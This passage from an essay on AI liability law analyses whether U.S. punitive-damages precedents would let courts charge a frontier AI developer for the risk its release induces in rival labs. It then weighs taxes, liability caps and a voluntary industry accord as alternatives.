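In Weil's drug trial example, A's own model causes $10 million of injury. A limit of nine times the compensation allows $90 million, which is less than A's own risk of $100 million, so the court would never reach the argument about induced risk. Under that limit, the injuries would have to exceed $11.1 million before induced risk could add anything, and $13.3 million before A could owe the full $120 million. If the limit were equal to the compensation, the injuries would have to exceed $100 million before induced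 risk could add anything.

Utah's judges had also reasoned that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, so any punishment should be large. The Supreme Court thought this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Weil's proposal depends on a similar idea, since it charges a developer after a small accident for the risk of a catastrophe that no court could deal with afterwards. State courts and legislatures could change their own rules, as Weil hopes, but they could not change a limit in the federal Constitution. A legislature could improve a plaintiff's chances by setting large civil penalties for comparable conduct, because the Supreme Court compares punitive awards with such penalties.

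The opinion also discusses an argument similar to race acceleration. Utah's judges had written that State Farm's profits from cheating customers could pressure other insurers to adopt the same tactics or go out of business. The Supreme Court quoted the passage and called the argument unconvincing. A's lawyers would certainly use this, but the context weakens it, because the Campbells were trying to justify evidence about other kinds of insurance claim that had nothing to do with how State Farm had treated them. The connection would be much closer if one under-tested release both injured the plaintiff and pushed B into dropping tests.

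### Danger to people outside the case

The larger obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). Jesse Williams was a heavy smoker who believed Philip Morris's assurances that cigarettes were safe. After he died, an Oregon jury awarded his widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages for deceit. Her lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other people like Williams there had been in the state over 40 years.

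The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. The defendant, a tobacco company, had no chance to defend itself against those people's claims, for example by showing that some of them knew smoking was dangerous. The jury would also have had to guess how many victims there were and how badly they had suffered. But a jury may consider danger to the public when deciding how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was, since conduct is usually worse when it endangers many people rather than a few.

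A plaintiff suing A could argue that this does not rule out Weil's calculation, because the Court was discussing injuries to other smokers, who could bring their own suits. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened, so the charge would not punish A twice for the same injury. The argument has some force, but the majority also said that courts may consider potential harm only if the defendant's conduct could have caused it to the plaintiff.

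Almost none of the $10 trillion loss would fall on the plaintiffs. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, it is $1,250 each. If a hundred people sue A, their combined loss in a catastrophe would be $125,000 on average, and at 10 chances in a million their expected loss is $1.25. The rest of the expected loss, about $100 million, falls on people who aren't suing. An expert who adds that amount to the award dollar for dollar is asking the jury to use it for more than judging how badly A behaved.

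That difficulty already affects A's own risk, and it is greater for induced risk, which is danger to strangers from another firm's model. The Court's worry about a fair defence applies strongly here, because to contest the $20 million, A would need to show what B's tests would have caught and why B's directors changed the date, and B is not in the courtroom. As the law stands, induced risk will probably not be a separate sum in an award. It may count as evidence of blameworthiness in the case of the provocative release, if A knew that B could not respond safely.

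Justice Stevens, dissenting, could not see the difference between counting harm to strangers as blameworthiness and punishing the defendant for it ("This nuance eludes me"). He argued that when a jury raises an award because more people were in danger, it is punishing the defendant for that danger. He has a point, so the distinction may affect what an expert is allowed to say more than it affects the size of the award. A defendant can ask the judge to guard against confusion, and a judge who takes the request seriously would probably let the expert explain how A's launch endangered the public but keep the $20 million figure from the jury.

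The rule does not always save the defendant money. According to *Philip Morris USA v. Williams (U.S. Supreme Court)*, a page by the company's lawyers, when the case went back to Oregon, the state's highest court refused to give Philip Morris any relief because its proposed jury instruction had other defects. The punitive award was about 97 times the compensation.

### When the estimate is poor

If a court is willing to consider a figure for induced risk but the evidence for it is weak, the court can exclude the figure, accept a low one, hear a range, or leave the matter to a tax or a regulator.

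Excluding induced risk is the natural choice when the suit concerns an accident with A's own model, because the precautions that would have prevented the accident would not have slowed B. But Weil's formula does not exclude it automatically. The formula's last fraction compares each plaintiff's injury with the average injury, so if all the injuries are equally unconnected to rivals' haste, the fraction is 1 and the whole $20 million stays in the calculation. The judge would have to subtract it from N, the total expected uninsurable harm, before applying the formula. This exclusion leaves no risk uncharged if B and C pay for their own haste.

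A low figure makes sense when rivals' files prove that the release had some effect but not how large it was. Suppose they show that A's release moved B and C forward by at least a quarter of a month each, and that no credible expert puts the danger below 1 chance in a million per month. The induced risk is then at least $5 million, which a court could charge with some confidence. But if every court used the lowest credible figure, developers would pay too little on average, and Weil's defence of rough jury estimates depends on the errors not all being in the same direction.

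With less cautious assumptions, A's release might account for half the speed-up, at 4 chances in a million per month. The induced risk is then $80 million, so the expert's range is $5 million to $80 million. A jury has to award one number, and the natural choice is an average. That average should allow for the chance that A's release slowed rivals down. If there is an 80 percent chance that the release added $20 million of risk and a 20 percent chance that it removed $10 million, the average is $14 million.

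Weil prefers to leave this kind of risk to other policies. In *The limits of liability*, he writes that liability is poorly suited to problems where no firm has enough reason to provide something that would benefit everyone, such as safety research. He suggests prizes and other public subsidies. Better safety research could reduce the danger of each month that B gains, whoever caused B to hurry.

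A tax could charge for induced risk without tracing it to particular releases, as California's land charge does for biofuel. If the industry's launches added $400 million of induced risk in a year with 20 frontier releases, firms would owe $20 million per release. A flat rate would be crude because a weak model doesn't push competitors to speed up, so the rate might rise with a model's capability. Courts would then have to leave induced risk out of damages, or firms would pay for it twice.

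Another arrangement is to cap liability, as the United States does for nuclear power. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits nuclear operators' liability to the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest that a federal body could similarly certify AI developers' safety practices, with a liability cap as the reward for cooperating. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the danger itself. It would also remove the charge for uninsurable harm, including A's, so the certifying body would have to consider how a release is likely to affect rivals, because nobody else would.

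No American regulator does this yet. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops. Gan concludes that in his model it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before. Even a fairly mild common limit on research would slow it. A limit that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would lower the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Courts would also not have to determine which firm had caused another to speed up.
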